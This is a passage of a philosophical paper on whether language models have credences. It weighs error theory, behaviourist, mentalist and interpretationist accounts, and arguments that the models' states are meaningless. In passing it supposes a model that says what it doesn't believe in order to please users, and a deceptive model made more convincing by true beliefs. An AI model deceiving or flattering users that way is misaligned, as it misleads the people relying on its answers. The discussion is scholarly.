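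The evidence for Goodman's view is mostly that some sentences sound odd, and he acknowledges that people used to thinking in probabilities may not hear the oddness. Researchers can also stipulate that by "confidence" they mean subjective probability. But the distinction affects how much a sceptic has to prove. Goodman treats a subjective probability as necessary but not sufficient for a degree of confidence. A model without credences would therefore have no confidence either, but a model with credences might still lack confidence if it never thought that anything was true. So showing that models have no all-or-nothing beliefs would show that they lack confidence in Goodman's sense, but not that they lack credences.

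### The error theory of morality

The idea that a whole class of statements could be in error together is most familiar from ethics. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that moral judgements commit people to objectively prescriptive facts, which require certain conduct whatever anyone wants, and that no such facts exist. Perl and Schroeder (2017), in *Attributing Error Without Taking a Stand*, distinguish two forms of this error theory. In the entailment form, "Gratuitous infliction of pain is wrong" is false because it entails that there are such facts, and there aren't any. In the presupposition form, both that sentence and its negation presuppose such facts, so both are in error.

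*Defending the Kratzerian presuppositional error theory* (2021) describes a problem for the entailment form. If no action is wrong, every action seems to be permitted, but the claim that an action is permitted is also a moral claim, so the error theorist seems committed to saying both that all actions are permitted and that none are. The paper's solution is to treat everyday moral talk as a case of semantic presupposition failure. On a well-known theory, what words like "must" and "may" mean in a given use depends on a standard for ranking possibilities. The paper treats that standard as undefined for everyday moral talk.

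Statements about credences raise a similar puzzle. For anyone who has a degree of confidence in a claim, "not more than 50% confident" and "at most 50% confident" are equivalent. If a sceptic says that a model isn't more than 50% confident that Fincher directed the film, her listeners may conclude that it is at most 50% confident, and so that it has doubts about Fincher. She wants to deny both conclusions. With conf undefined, she can reject the inference, because the two phrases are equivalent only when there is a degree of confidence to compare with 50%.

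Perl and Schroeder value the presupposition form of error theory because it lets an error theorist stay out of moral disputes. They imagine that T. M. Scanlon thinks it wrong for Catherine to press a certain button and that Derek Parfit thinks it isn't. An error theorist who says only that Scanlon is mistaken seems to side with Parfit. If she says instead that both men presuppose something false, she sides with neither. A sceptic about credences can say the same of two teams when one reports that a model is 75% confident and the other reports 40%.

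She also needs to be able to express her view. Perl and Schroeder observe that "Killing isn't morally permissible; it's not true that it's morally impermissible, either" is a strange thing to say, but that people can understand it as a rejection of morality. They explain this by local accommodation, in which a listener treats the presupposition as part of what the speaker is denying. She can likewise say "The model isn't sure that Fincher directed it, and it isn't unsure either," and most listeners would take her to mean that the model has no such attitudes.

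### Which version fits credences

Several versions of the presupposition form differ in how they relate what a speaker takes for granted to what she asserts. Perl and Schroeder hold that a sentence with a presupposition expresses two separate contents. "Mark has stopped drinking diet soda" expresses the presupposed content that he used to drink it and the asserted content that he doesn't drink it now. Their evidence is that someone who is glad that Mark has stopped is glad that he doesn't drink it now, and may be sorry that he used to. On this view, the asserted content of the moral sentence about pain is only that if anything is objectively prescriptive, it forbids inflicting pain gratuitously. There can be good evidence for that even if nothing is objectively prescriptive.

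For credences, the separate contents would be that the model has a degree of confidence about Fincher and that, if it has one, it is 75%. Separating them makes some sense, since better measurement bears on the second but does little to establish the first. But if the first is false, the second is true whatever number it contains, just like the cautious conditional report. A rival view of presupposition holds that the two contents can't be cleanly separated. If that view is right, the error theorist can't endorse one half of a moral claim while rejecting the other, so she loses the neutrality that Perl and Schroeder promise her. The rival view seems to fit credences better, because "75%" gives the size of something, and it is hard to say what remains of the claim if that thing doesn't exist.

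Kalf (2018), in *Presupposition Error Theory*, draws a different distinction, between semantic and pragmatic presupposition. If a sentence's semantic presupposition is false, the sentence is neither true nor false. A pragmatic presupposition is something speakers treat as common ground when they use the sentence. Kalf argues that the semantic version is implausible in ethics but the pragmatic version is plausible. On this view, speakers who make moral claims pragmatically presuppose that there are categorical moral reasons of rationality.

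On its own, the pragmatic version is too weak to support the credence objection. Robert Stalnaker, who developed the pragmatic account, pointed out that this kind of presupposition failure needn't affect a sentence's truth value. Suppose everyone at a conference takes it for granted that all chatbots have credences, and one speaker says that a certain chatbot is 75% confident. If that chatbot does have a credence of 0.75, her claim is true even if another chatbot has no credences and the shared assumption is therefore false. To show that an attribution fails, the objector has to show that the sentence can't be true unless the model in question has the credence attributed to it.

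The semantic version provides that link. If conf is undefined for a model, no report that needs a value from it is true. The semantic version also looks more natural here than in ethics, because "75% confident" has an obvious place for a quantity, while it takes a substantial theory to show that "wrong" involves an objective prescription. Critics of the moral version have questioned that theory, and a defender of Perl and Schroeder can't answer them just by pointing out how useful the presupposition would be. The corresponding dispute about credences is over what else must be true of the quantity, such as whether a credence must help to cause behaviour.

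The comparison with ethics has a limit, however. If Mackie is right, nothing is objectively prescriptive, so no action is wrong and the problem is with the moral concepts themselves. Under the presupposition error objection, people do have credences, and the concept of a credence is sound when applied to the right things. In Goodman's terms, conf is defined for people and undefined for language models. A closer comparison may be with "bachelor", which according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presupposes that its subject is an adult male. Calling a filing cabinet a bachelor is a mistake about the filing cabinet and gives no reason to doubt that bachelors exist.

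This means that the sceptic about credences, unlike the moral error theorist, must identify something that people have and models lack, and show that credences require it. Her conclusion is also more exposed to new evidence, because a later model might have what earlier ones lacked. She could avoid this task by joining the philosophers Goodman mentions who question whether the notion of subjective probability is in good standing even for people. Her view would then be a full counterpart of Mackie's, but the objection would no longer be specific to language models.

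## What a system must have in order to have credences

A sceptic who thinks that people have credences and language models don't has to say what the models lack, and her answer will depend on what she takes a credence to be. Behaviourists regard credences as formal constructs derived from an agent's pattern of choices, while mentalists regard them as real mental states that help cause behaviour. Interpretationists hold that a system has a credence if we can predict its behaviour well enough by attributing that credence to it and assuming it is rational. The same model could have credences on one account and lack them on another.

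### Credences as a pattern in choices

Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if Fincher directed *Fight Club* and nothing if he didn't. Dana will buy it for less than 75 cents but not for more. If she is trying to make as much money as she can on average, her credence that he directed it is 0.75. At a price of 70 cents she gains 30 cents if he did and loses 70 if he didn't, so she expects to gain 0.75 × 30 − 0.25 × 70, or 5 cents. At 80 cents she expects to lose 5 cents.

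The statistician Leonard Savage extended this reasoning from single bets to everything an agent might choose. In his theory, an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. Taking an umbrella, for example, leads to a dry walk if it rains and a needless burden if it doesn't. Savage's axioms constrain the agent's preferences among acts. If she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C. Another axiom, the sure-thing principle, requires that her preference between two acts not depend on states in which they have the same outcome. Savage proved that if her preferences satisfy all the axioms, there is exactly one credence function that, combined with a suitable utility function, represents her as always preferring the act with the higher expected utility. The utility function is also unique except for its zero point and unit, which can be chosen freely, as they can for a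 temperature scale.

For a behaviourist, having credences is just having preferences of this kind, whatever goes on inside the agent. The presupposition would therefore be true of a language model whose choices satisfied the axioms. A researcher could offer the model pairs of options in many prompts and check whether one credence function and one utility function fit all its choices. She could test only a sample, because the axioms cover every act anyone could construct from the states and outcomes. A single cycle, in which the model chose A over B, B over C and C over A, would violate the axioms. People sometimes choose in cycles too, so in practice a behaviourist has to accept an approximate fit.

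Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that this approach suits language models, because it isn't clear that the models have preferences. Experimenters can get a person to report her credence honestly by paying her according to the Brier score, for example a dollar minus the square of her error. If her credence is 0.75, she expects to earn about 81 cents by reporting 0.75 and about 77 cents by reporting 0.95, so she expects to earn more by being honest. A language model can't receive the money, and Herrmann and Levinstein see no reason to think that it would care about money if it could.

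A behaviourist can reply that a model need not care about money to have a preference for it. If the model consistently chose as someone who wanted money would, it would have that preference in the only sense behaviourists recognise. The range of behaviour to test has also grown. Herrmann and Levinstein wrote in 2024 that language models don't engage in long-term planning, but Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe coding agents that break a task into parts, run tests and change their approach when a plan fails.

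### Why choices do not fix the number

Savage's theorem yields exactly one credence function only because it makes assumptions about how the agent values things and how she decides. One assumption is that an outcome is worth the same to her in every state of the world. Dana might instead have a credence of 0.6 that Fincher directed the film and value money twice as much if he did, perhaps because she would spend it on celebrating. At a price of 75 cents, her expected gain in value is then 0.6 × 2 × 25 = 30 and her expected loss is 0.4 × 75 = 30, so she again stops buying at 75 cents.

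The philosopher Lyle Zynda questioned a different assumption, that the agent maximises expected utility. In *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000), he replaced each credence *c* with a number *b*, where

$$b = 9c + 1$$

These numbers run from 1 to 10. Dana's credence of 0.75 that Fincher directed the film becomes 7.75, and her credence of 0.25 that he didn't becomes 3.25. They add up to 11, so they aren't probabilities. Suppose she decides by subtracting 1 from each number, multiplying each result by the corresponding gain or loss, and adding the products. At 70 cents this gives 6.75 × 30 − 2.25 × 70, or 45, so she buys the ticket. At 80 cents it gives −45, so she refuses. The total is always nine times the expected utility, so both descriptions predict the same choice in every case, and no bet could show which is true of her.

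The same trick works with functions that distort the original credences more than the one that turns 0.75 into 7.75, which might be dismissed as a change of units. If we square Dana's credences, we get about 0.56 and 0.06, so she is nine times as confident that Fincher directed the film as that he didn't, rather than three times. A decision rule that starts by taking the square roots of these numbers still gives the same choices. If outcomes have a constant value, her choices show which proposition she is more confident in, but not by how much, unless something besides choice settles which rule she follows.

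A behaviourist can adopt the familiar rule by convention, because it is simple. Statements about credences can then be true, but the figure 0.75 reflects the convention as well as the agent. This will not satisfy anyone who wants the figure to describe a state inside a language model. However many of the model's choices they observed, they would also need evidence of how it makes them.

### Credences as internal causes

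Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models should be read as mentalists. If researchers meant credences in the behaviourist sense, they would support their claims with evidence that the models choose consistently, but they cite the models' reported confidence and how often the models give each answer. Researchers also say that confidence measures give insight into how a model processes information. A behaviourist credence couldn't give that insight, because it is a formal construct derived from the model's choices and causes nothing.

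The argument from evidence is the weaker of the two, because a reply is arguably a choice and a behaviourist could therefore cite replies as evidence of credences. Still, a hundred answers to one question fall far short of the pattern of choices that Savage's theorem needs. The argument from insight applies to any researcher who wants to know why a model answered as it did, including most who study honesty and deception.

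Keeling and Street also take researchers to mean the kind of credences humans have, not look-alikes, or "schmedences". Brains and computers can share a kind of state only if it can be built from different materials. The simplest view that allows this is functionalism, which defines a mental state by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states. Similarly, anything that keeps time in the right way is a clock, whether it contains a pendulum or a quartz crystal. For a functionalist, a credence that it will rain is whatever state is strengthened by dark clouds, leads people who want to stay dry to take umbrellas, and raises their confidence that the match is off. Keeling and Street combine functionalism with computationalism, the view that the states with these roles are computational. They point out that someone can accept both views about credences without accepting them about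 conscious experience, so a model could have credences without feeling anything.

On the mentalist account, the presupposition is true of a language model if some state inside it plays the role of a credence. How hard this condition is to meet depends on how much detail the role includes. Human confidence fades with forgetting, shifts with mood and affects how quickly people answer. A network might contain a state that responded to evidence and guided its output but did none of these things. That state is a credence if the role includes only responding to evidence and guiding output, but a schmedence (a similar state that isn't a credence) if the role includes all the detail of the human case. Keeling and Street don't say how close the match must be, so a sceptic who insists on "the same kind of state" still has to specify which similarities count.

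Mentalists also disagree about what sort of mental state a credence is. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, defends the view that every credence is a thought about how strongly the evidence supports something. On this view, if Amy has a credence of 0.5 that her package has arrived, she thinks this is 50% probable on her evidence. Critics object that young children and animals seem to lack the concept of probability that such a thought requires.

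In a well-known counterexample, an informed mathematician tells Amy that the same package has arrived if and only if a certain mathematical claim is true. She knows that this evidence settles the matter, so the probability on her evidence must be 0 or 1, but she can't do the mathematics and reasonably ends up with a credence near 0.5. Lennertz replies that Amy may accept the middling probability as a guide to action without believing that it is correct. Because the dispute is unresolved, it would be unfair to require a language model to have thoughts about probability before crediting it with credences. If Lennertz's view is right, however, a model that really thought "this is 75% likely" might have a credence simply by having that thought.

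### Credences as the best interpretation

Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett attribute beliefs and desires on the basis of behaviour, but they require more than a formal fit with an agent's choices. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), they hold that to have beliefs and desires is to behave, in speech and otherwise, in ways that make rational sense given those beliefs and desires.

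David Lewis gave a detailed version in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He imagined starting with all the physical facts about a man called Karl and working out what Karl believes, desires and means. The attributed beliefs and desires have to make sense of Karl's behaviour, but they should also be reasonable for someone with his history. In a passage that Herrmann and Levinstein quote, Lewis says we should even attribute to Karl the errors we would have made "if our evidence and training had been like his".

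This appeal to evidence can help when choices alone don't settle what someone's credences are. Suppose Dana got her information about Fincher from a film guide that she knows is right three times out of four, and nothing suggests that she would value money more if he had directed the film. A credence of 0.75 then makes better sense of her than a credence of 0.6 with an odd attitude to money. An interpretationist can also reject Zynda's alternative decision rules by arguing that expected utility is our best theory of rational choice. A critic may answer that this preference is the interpreter's and isn't evidence about Dana, but interpretationists hold that there are no facts about Dana's credences beyond what the best interpretation of her says they are.

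On this account, the presupposition would be true of a language model if the best interpretation of its behaviour included degrees of confidence. Its quasi-credences, in Chalmers's sense, would then be real credences. An interpreter would also have to find goals, because interpretationists treat beliefs and desires as a package. A belief that the shop is open explains a walk to the shop only if the walker wants something there. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think a lack of limbs rules out goals, since a person who could act only by writing text could still have beliefs and desires. A coding agent that adds a test before it rewrites a file is easy to interpret as wanting to fix a bug and being fairly sure but not certain that the bug is in that file.

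Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless find the evidence inconclusive. An agent's goals come from the user's prompt, and it usually starts each session without memories of the last. They think the most serious problem is that a small change of wording can change a model's behaviour a great deal, which makes it hard to explain all its behaviour by one set of beliefs and goals. They suggest two possible replies. Each session may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, in which case agents in different sessions needn't agree. Or the model may have a single underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and give conflicting answers because it sometimes says what it doesn't believe.

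Treating each session as a separate agent works well for chess and poetry, where the agents have different tasks. It works badly if the model changes its answer about Fincher only because someone rephrased the question. Each answer would then come from a different agent, whose credence lasts for one reply, and attributing that credence would predict nothing beyond the reply it was based on. The suggestion that the model is hiding its beliefs avoids this problem, but it needs support from other behaviour, because otherwise one could use it to defend any system against the charge that it has no stable beliefs.

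### Which demands belong to the concept

An account of credences can demand too much. Finlay (2008), in *The Error in the Error Theory*, makes this kind of complaint against Mackie's error theory of morality. He argues that moral judgements could be true even if everyone who makes them wrongly assumes that morality has absolute authority. For centuries nearly everyone took water to be an element, but that mistake didn't make their other claims about water false. An ancient mariner who believes in absolute motion still says something true when he reports that an anchored ship has stayed still while another has drifted.

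Speakers apply "witch" only to someone they suppose to have supernatural powers, so if nobody has such powers, every claim that someone is a witch is false. Finlay calls criteria of this kind essential application conditions. An assumption that speakers share but don't use as a criterion can turn out to be false without making their statements false.

We can find the criteria for "credence" by imagining people who lack some feature and asking whether competent speakers would still say they have credences. Obeying the rules of probability is not a criterion, since people who break those rules still count as having credences. A present feeling of confidence isn't required either, because a woman who is asleep can still be fairly confident that her train leaves at nine. Other features seem essential, such as being confident *that* something is the case, since a confident temperament alone doesn't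 amount to a credence.

Some connection with action also seems essential. A man might say he is 95% sure the ice will hold, yet never step onto it, even though he badly wants to cross, wouldn't be bothered by a 5% risk and has no other reason to stay on the bank. Most people would conclude that he isn't that sure. The example doesn't show whether the connection must depend on an internal state, as mentalists think, or can consist in the pattern of behaviour itself. But anyone who says that a model hedged *because* it was unsure is giving a causal explanation, which requires an internal state even if having a credence doesn't.

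The example of water can also help the sceptic. On a popular view that Finlay discusses, "water" names the stuff in our rivers and seas, whatever that turns out to be, so people could be wrong about its composition and still say true things about it. On the same view, a liquid that looked and behaved like water but had a different composition wouldn't be water. If "credence" works like this, it names whatever underlies human confidence, and a state in a language model that did the same job in a different way might not qualify. Functionalists hold that "credence" works like "clock", which applies to anything that does the job. They can point out that people judge one another's confidence by what they say and do, and did so for thousands of years before anyone knew what a neuron was. But people also recognised water by how it looked and behaved long before they knew about molecules, so the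 point favours functionalism without proving it.

A state may not need to fit the role of a credence perfectly to count as one. Lewis held that if nothing fits a theory exactly, its terms can still name whatever comes close enough. Nothing in a human head has the exact values and perfect consistency that decision theory gives to credences, but something may come close enough to count as credences. This tolerance has a limit, which is why chemists didn't conclude that phlogiston, the substance they had once thought flammable materials release as they burn, was oxygen, which burning takes in.

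### The same standard applied to people

The objection singles out language models only if people meet the standard it uses. A sceptic might require an exact number for every proposition, with all the numbers obeying the rules of probability. For thirty yes-or-no questions, that would mean a number for each of the 2³⁰ possible combinations of answers, which is more than a billion. In *Intention as a Model for Belief* (2014), the philosopher Richard Holton doubts that people have credences at all, because minds as limited as ours couldn't manage them. He thinks people mostly have plain beliefs, along with partial beliefs in which they keep more than one possibility open.

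Experiments on human judgement make the strict standard less plausible. In a 1983 study, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active woman called Linda and asked students which was more probable, that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and a feminist. About 85% chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People's probability judgements also change with how an event is described. Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994 that participants put the probability that a death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. When other participants judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their average estimates added up to 73%.

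A defender of human credences could say that these people had coherent credences but reported them badly. Keeling and Street suggest something similar when they say that a person's credence plausibly disposes her to report figures close to it, so a single report is an unreliable guide. If this explanation is available for people, it must also be available for language models. So if a model's stated confidence varies from one reply to the next, that alone doesn't show that the model has no underlying credence.

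If the sceptic keeps the strict standard, she must therefore accept that people don't have credences either, and that most work in psychology and economics that mentions degrees of belief makes the same presupposition error. If she instead relaxes the standard until ordinary people meet it, she must apply the relaxed version to the models too. Mistakes like those people make in the Linda problem would then be only weak evidence that a model lacks credences.

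Models might fail even a relaxed standard of coherence. People who commit the conjunction fallacy in the Linda problem still carry umbrellas when they expect rain, check the timetable when they aren't sure of the train, and mostly say and do things that fit the same degree of confidence. Because of this general agreement, their errors look like flaws in credences they do have. If a model's answers, choices and internal states didn't agree in this way, pointing to human incoherence wouldn't support attributing credences to it.

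### Conditions for a full mentalist answer

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether a representation inside a language model is belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They treat all four as matters of degree. The criteria are meant to ensure both that the representation functions as a belief in the model and that it is useful to the people studying the model. Only the first purpose matters to whether the model has credences, so the criteria need to be sorted by which purpose they serve.

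Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right where we would expect the model to be right. A representation that comes in degrees should do well on a measure like the Brier score. Herrmann and Levinstein include this requirement because true beliefs should help to explain why the model performs so well. They acknowledge that a model trained on carefully chosen falsehoods could have reasonable beliefs that were nearly all false, but they prefer accuracy because it is easier to test than reasonableness. Responsiveness to evidence is therefore a better condition for having credences, and accuracy is a sign of it. Accuracy can also be misleading, since a representation of what most people in the West believe would score well on any test made up of settled facts.

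To be coherent, the representation should be roughly consistent, which includes treating different wordings of the same claim alike, and it should extend to logical combinations of claims. A method that can read the model's confidence that Paris is in France and its confidence that Proust was French should also be able to read its confidence that both are true. Uniformity requires that the same method work across subjects, from cities to numbers. This is mainly a convenience for researchers. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would still have beliefs in some sense, so a lack of uniformity makes credences harder to find but doesn't show that there are none.

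The use requirement is that the model draws on the representation, in the way appropriate to a belief, when it produces its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple on a walk in the rain. Researchers alter the model's activations so that it represents the claim that umbrellas keep people dry as false. If it then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that the representation was guiding its advice. The test is harder to apply than this example suggests, because a belief's effect on the output depends on the model's aims. For example, having more true beliefs would make an honest model more informative, but it would make a deceptive model more convincing.

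Responsiveness to evidence is another difficulty, because a model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an argument based on the work of the philosopher Grace Helton, who holds that people don't truly have a belief if they are unable to revise it when given strong evidence against it. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do learn from the text in their prompts, and cite a study in which GPT-2, an early language model, improved with each added example much as an ideal Bayesian reasoner would. An instance of a model may therefore be able to revise beliefs even if the weights can't.

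*Are language models rational?* describes a stronger belief as one that is harder to give up given new evidence. Such a belief often has a higher credence, but not always. Someone who has seen ten thousand tosses of a fair coin will hardly change their credence of 0.5 that the next will land heads, but they may quickly abandon a credence of 0.9 based on a stranger's remark. Measuring how hard it is to change a model's answer therefore doesn't, by itself, measure the model's credence.

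The six conditions below combine these criteria with the gaps that Keeling and Street find in the evidence. A model should meet them about as well as an ordinary person does, though it need not on every subject. A behaviourist or an interpretationist could accept less, because neither requires a particular internal state.

1. The state concerns a proposition. It has to be about whether Fincher directed the film, and not only about which word comes next, and it should combine with other such states as the propositions themselves combine.
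2. It comes in degrees, and the degree reflects how much weight the model gives to the possibility that the proposition is true. An internal label that says only "true" or "false" could be a belief but not a credence.
3. It is belief-like and not desire-like. *Are language models rational?* expresses the difference by saying that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining oneself to be a head chef. In practice, making an outcome more attractive to the model, without giving it any new evidence, shouldn't by itself raise the state.
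4. It responds to evidence. Relevant information in the context should raise or lower it in roughly the right direction, and irrelevant information should mostly leave it alone.
5. It is stable across wordings. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should produce about the same value when the rest of the context is the same.
6. It guides action. Changing the state should change what the model says and does in ways that make sense given its apparent goals, and this should hold for tasks other than answering the question that researchers used to find it.

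## Arguments that language models have no credences

A sceptic who defends the strong version of the objection needs a positive reason to think that language models have no credences. She might look for one in how developers train the models, in doubts about whether the models' words and internal states mean anything, or in the difficulty of saying exactly what would have the credences.

### Whether text prediction makes credences idle

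Sceptics often argue that the statistical patterns a model learns in pretraining explain everything it writes about Fincher, so positing a credence would add nothing to the explanation.

Keeling and colleagues call this a debunking argument. They say it succeeds only if the statistical explanation is incompatible with the mental one and is also the better explanation.

Explanations of the same behaviour at different levels often don't compete. A neuroscientist could in principle explain why Dana paid 70 cents for her ticket by tracing signals through her brain, and few people would conclude that she had no opinion about Fincher. Some philosophers think that a complete physical explanation leaves mental states with nothing to cause. But their reasoning counts against human credences as much as a model's, so it can't support an objection that applies only to models.

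Facts about how a model was trained don't obviously rule out credences either. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is next-token prediction, and it is also a logic problem. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of treating prediction as all that a trained model does. This mistake overlooks later training, which optimises the model for other things, and it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of the system. Natural selection favours hawks that reproduce, for example, but hawks can also see.

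Prediction can even give a model a use for credences. Suppose a program picks one of two coins at random, one fair and one that lands heads 90% of the time, and prints a series of tosses of that coin. After three heads in a row, the probability that it picked the biased coin is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9^3}{0.5 \times 0.9^3 + 0.5 \times 0.5^3} \approx 0.85$$

The probability that the next toss lands heads is then 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5, or about 0.84. A network that predicts the tosses well behaves as if it were tracking which coin is in use. It might actually be doing so, or it might just have memorised the right prediction for each count of heads and tails.

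Goldstein and Levinstein describe a 2024 experiment in which Shai and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on sequences from processes whose hidden state kept changing. The networks' activations carried information about the hidden state, arranged much like the probabilities an optimal predictor would assign. They also carried information about possible futures beyond the next token. Goldstein and Levinstein say this information in effect represents the network's credences. That interpretation is generous, since a state could carry the right probabilities without guiding anything except prediction. But the experiment shows that training on prediction can produce graded states about something other than the next token.

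Where the explanations do compete, the statistical one has the advantage of assuming less. Keeling and colleagues reply that simplicity decides between two explanations only when they are otherwise equally good. "The model learned to predict text" would explain the answer "Coppola" as well as the answer "Fincher", so we can't use it to predict which the model will give. We can predict more if we suppose that the model is 75% confident of Fincher. We can then expect it to accept some bets and refuse others, and to become less confident if it reads good evidence for Coppola.

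Debunking arguments work better against models' self-reports. Keeling and colleagues accept that training on human descriptions of experience plausibly fully explains why a model reports conscious experiences, and that this explanation competes with the idea that it has them. Keeling and Street set aside statements such as "I'm 95% sure" for the same reason. This removes one kind of evidence for credences, but it doesn't show that models have none.

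### Shallow patterns

The sceptic can improve the argument by saying that models rely on *shallow* patterns, such as which names tend to appear near the title of a film. This explanation competes with one that appeals to credences, because it predicts that a model's apparent confidence will be unreliable when a question is unlike those in its training text. Millière and Buckner describe the sophisticated form of this view, on which models mostly succeed by interpolating between cases similar to their training examples and don't generalise reliably to other cases.

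Some failures fit this prediction. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and a surgeon refuses to operate on the injured boy because "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Keeling and colleagues report that models have given this answer even to versions in which the mother died. They compare this to how people readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, though the Ark was Noah's. We don't conclude that these people have no beliefs about Noah. Some failures have a more mundane cause. A model may miscount the r's in "strawberry" because it receives the word as a few tokens and has no direct access to the letters.

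Other results count against the shallow-pattern view. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which models trained only on text with adjacent subjects and verbs still made verbs agree with subjects many words away. The evidence can be mixed even for a single system. Othello-GPT is a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that it represents the state of the board, but they also cite later research suggesting that it picks its moves with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general principles.

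Shallow patterns therefore explain some model behaviour well. But the strong version of the objection is that no language model has a credence about anything, so shallow patterns would have to explain far more. A model that gets the altered riddle wrong might still weigh evidence about a patient, and a sceptic would have to explain that behaviour separately.

### Whether Keeling and Street have changed their position

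In 2024, Keeling and Street left it to defenders of credences to show why statistical patterns weren't a sufficient explanation. Their 2025 paper on debunking, written with Alex Grzankowski and Henry Shevlin, puts more of the burden on the sceptic. The four let everyday attributions of undemanding mental states stand until they are defeated, and they find the usual attempts to defeat them inconclusive. By that standard, statistical patterns are a serious rival to credences only if the patterns are shallow, because the fact that a model learned from text rules out very little.

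The later paper mentions credences only in its notes and changes almost nothing about the case for attributing them to language models. Its example of an undemanding account of belief comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, for whom a belief that *p* is an internal state that has *p* as its content and plays the causal role of a belief. That account does not require the state to come in degrees, and the lack of evidence for degrees was one of Keeling and Street's main reservations in 2024. One can consistently hold that it is reasonable to attribute beliefs to language models by default and that the case for credences is still open.

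### Whether a model's words mean anything

A credence has to be about something. If nothing in a model concerns Fincher, the model can't be 75% confident that he directed a film. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's text has no literal meaning. They claim that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and that language models lack these intentions.

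In one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she believes that a flying mammal is stuck there. Everyone else can see that the thing in the window is a piece of sports equipment. What she said still seems false, so she must have been talking about the animal, and her intention seems to have made this so. They extend the point to all words. The same sounds and marks could belong to any number of possible languages, so a speaker's attitudes are needed to settle which conventions she is following. These attitudes needn't be conscious or easy to put into words. It is enough that Sita has separate concepts for the two kinds of bat and that one of them explains why she spoke.

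The sceptic can't directly infer that models have no credences from the claim that their words are meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the words are meaningless partly because they think models lack the necessary beliefs and intentions, so using that conclusion to show that models lack beliefs would be circular. Someone with plenty of opinions can also produce meaningless words, as when she talks nonsense in her sleep. The sceptic instead needs Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasons for thinking that the states inside a model aren't about bats or films.

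One reason is that tokens correspond poorly to meanings. The tokenizer divides text into frequent sequences of characters, which may not be units of meaning, and it gives "bat" the same number whether the word refers to the animal or to cricket equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that an internal state involving the vector for "bat" (the list of numbers that represents the word) can't determine which kind of bat is meant. This is true of the vector that enters the network, but attention then mixes in information from the surrounding words, so the two uses of "bat" can end up with very different vectors.

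Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that, since a model learns to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs it has are about statistical correlations between tokens. This is close to the redescription fallacy, because it infers what the trained system represents from its training objective. The argument would also undermine premise 3 as it stands, because a model with a credence of 0.75 that "Fincher" comes next would have a credence, though only about text. The objection would then have to be narrowed to the claim that models have no credences about anything other than text, which would still rule out most of the attributions that researchers care about.

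### Whether a model's states represent the world

A more general worry behind these points is that nothing about a set of numbers determines what it represents. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that the same kind of network can process images, brain scans or sequences of amino acids, and they see no way for it to encode which of these its vectors stand for. The firing of neurons raises a similar puzzle, and philosophers have several theories of what gives mental states their content. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions drawn from these theories.

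- The state carries information about what it represents. A probe could tell from Othello-GPT's activations whether a square was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%.
- The state helps to cause behaviour. When researchers edited the activations that stood for a square, the network's predicted moves changed accordingly.
- The state supports familiar kinds of reasoning. Othello-GPT can work out permissible moves even for boards that no legal game could produce.
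- Relations among the states mirror relations among the things represented. After seeing examples that paired names for reds with their numerical colour codes, GPT-3 could pair names for blues with theirs.
- The state arose through a process that selected it for a function. Training favours weights that reduce prediction error, somewhat as natural selection favours traits that help an animal survive and reproduce.

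This evidence shows that the general worry would also count against brain states, since numbers inside a network can have the features these theories use to explain how brain states represent things. It doesn't show that any particular chatbot has a state about Fincher, because it comes from several systems, one of which plays only Othello.

The sceptic's best reply draws on the last condition. If training selected a state because it helped to predict text, perhaps the state represents text. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss toads, whose perceptual states respond to small, dark, moving objects. Evolution favoured these states because they helped toads to catch flies, but on the theory Goldstein and Levinstein describe, the states represent small, dark, moving objects rather than flies. Similarly, a model's state might have helped to predict text by tracking who directed what. It could then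 be about directors, even though training rewarded the prediction of words. Whether the state represents text or directors depends on a dispute about representation that isn't specific to language models.

Text-only models have never encountered a bat, and some sceptics think this prevents them from representing one. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that bats cause people to write about bats, and that this writing shapes the model. They add that many newer models process images as well as text, so the problem wouldn't affect all of them.

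Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever developed a similar idea in 2021. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the idea is that a system can refer to an object if the object is the dominant source of a set of information the system received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that many people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer were the dominant source for the name, a model that gave some other Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. But this objection again assumes that the model has one vector for the name in every context. A more serious objection is that most effects don't represent their causes, just as a dent in a car isn't about the lamp post that caused it. Goldstein and Levinstein's conditions on information, behaviour and structure help with this, because they rule out most such cases.

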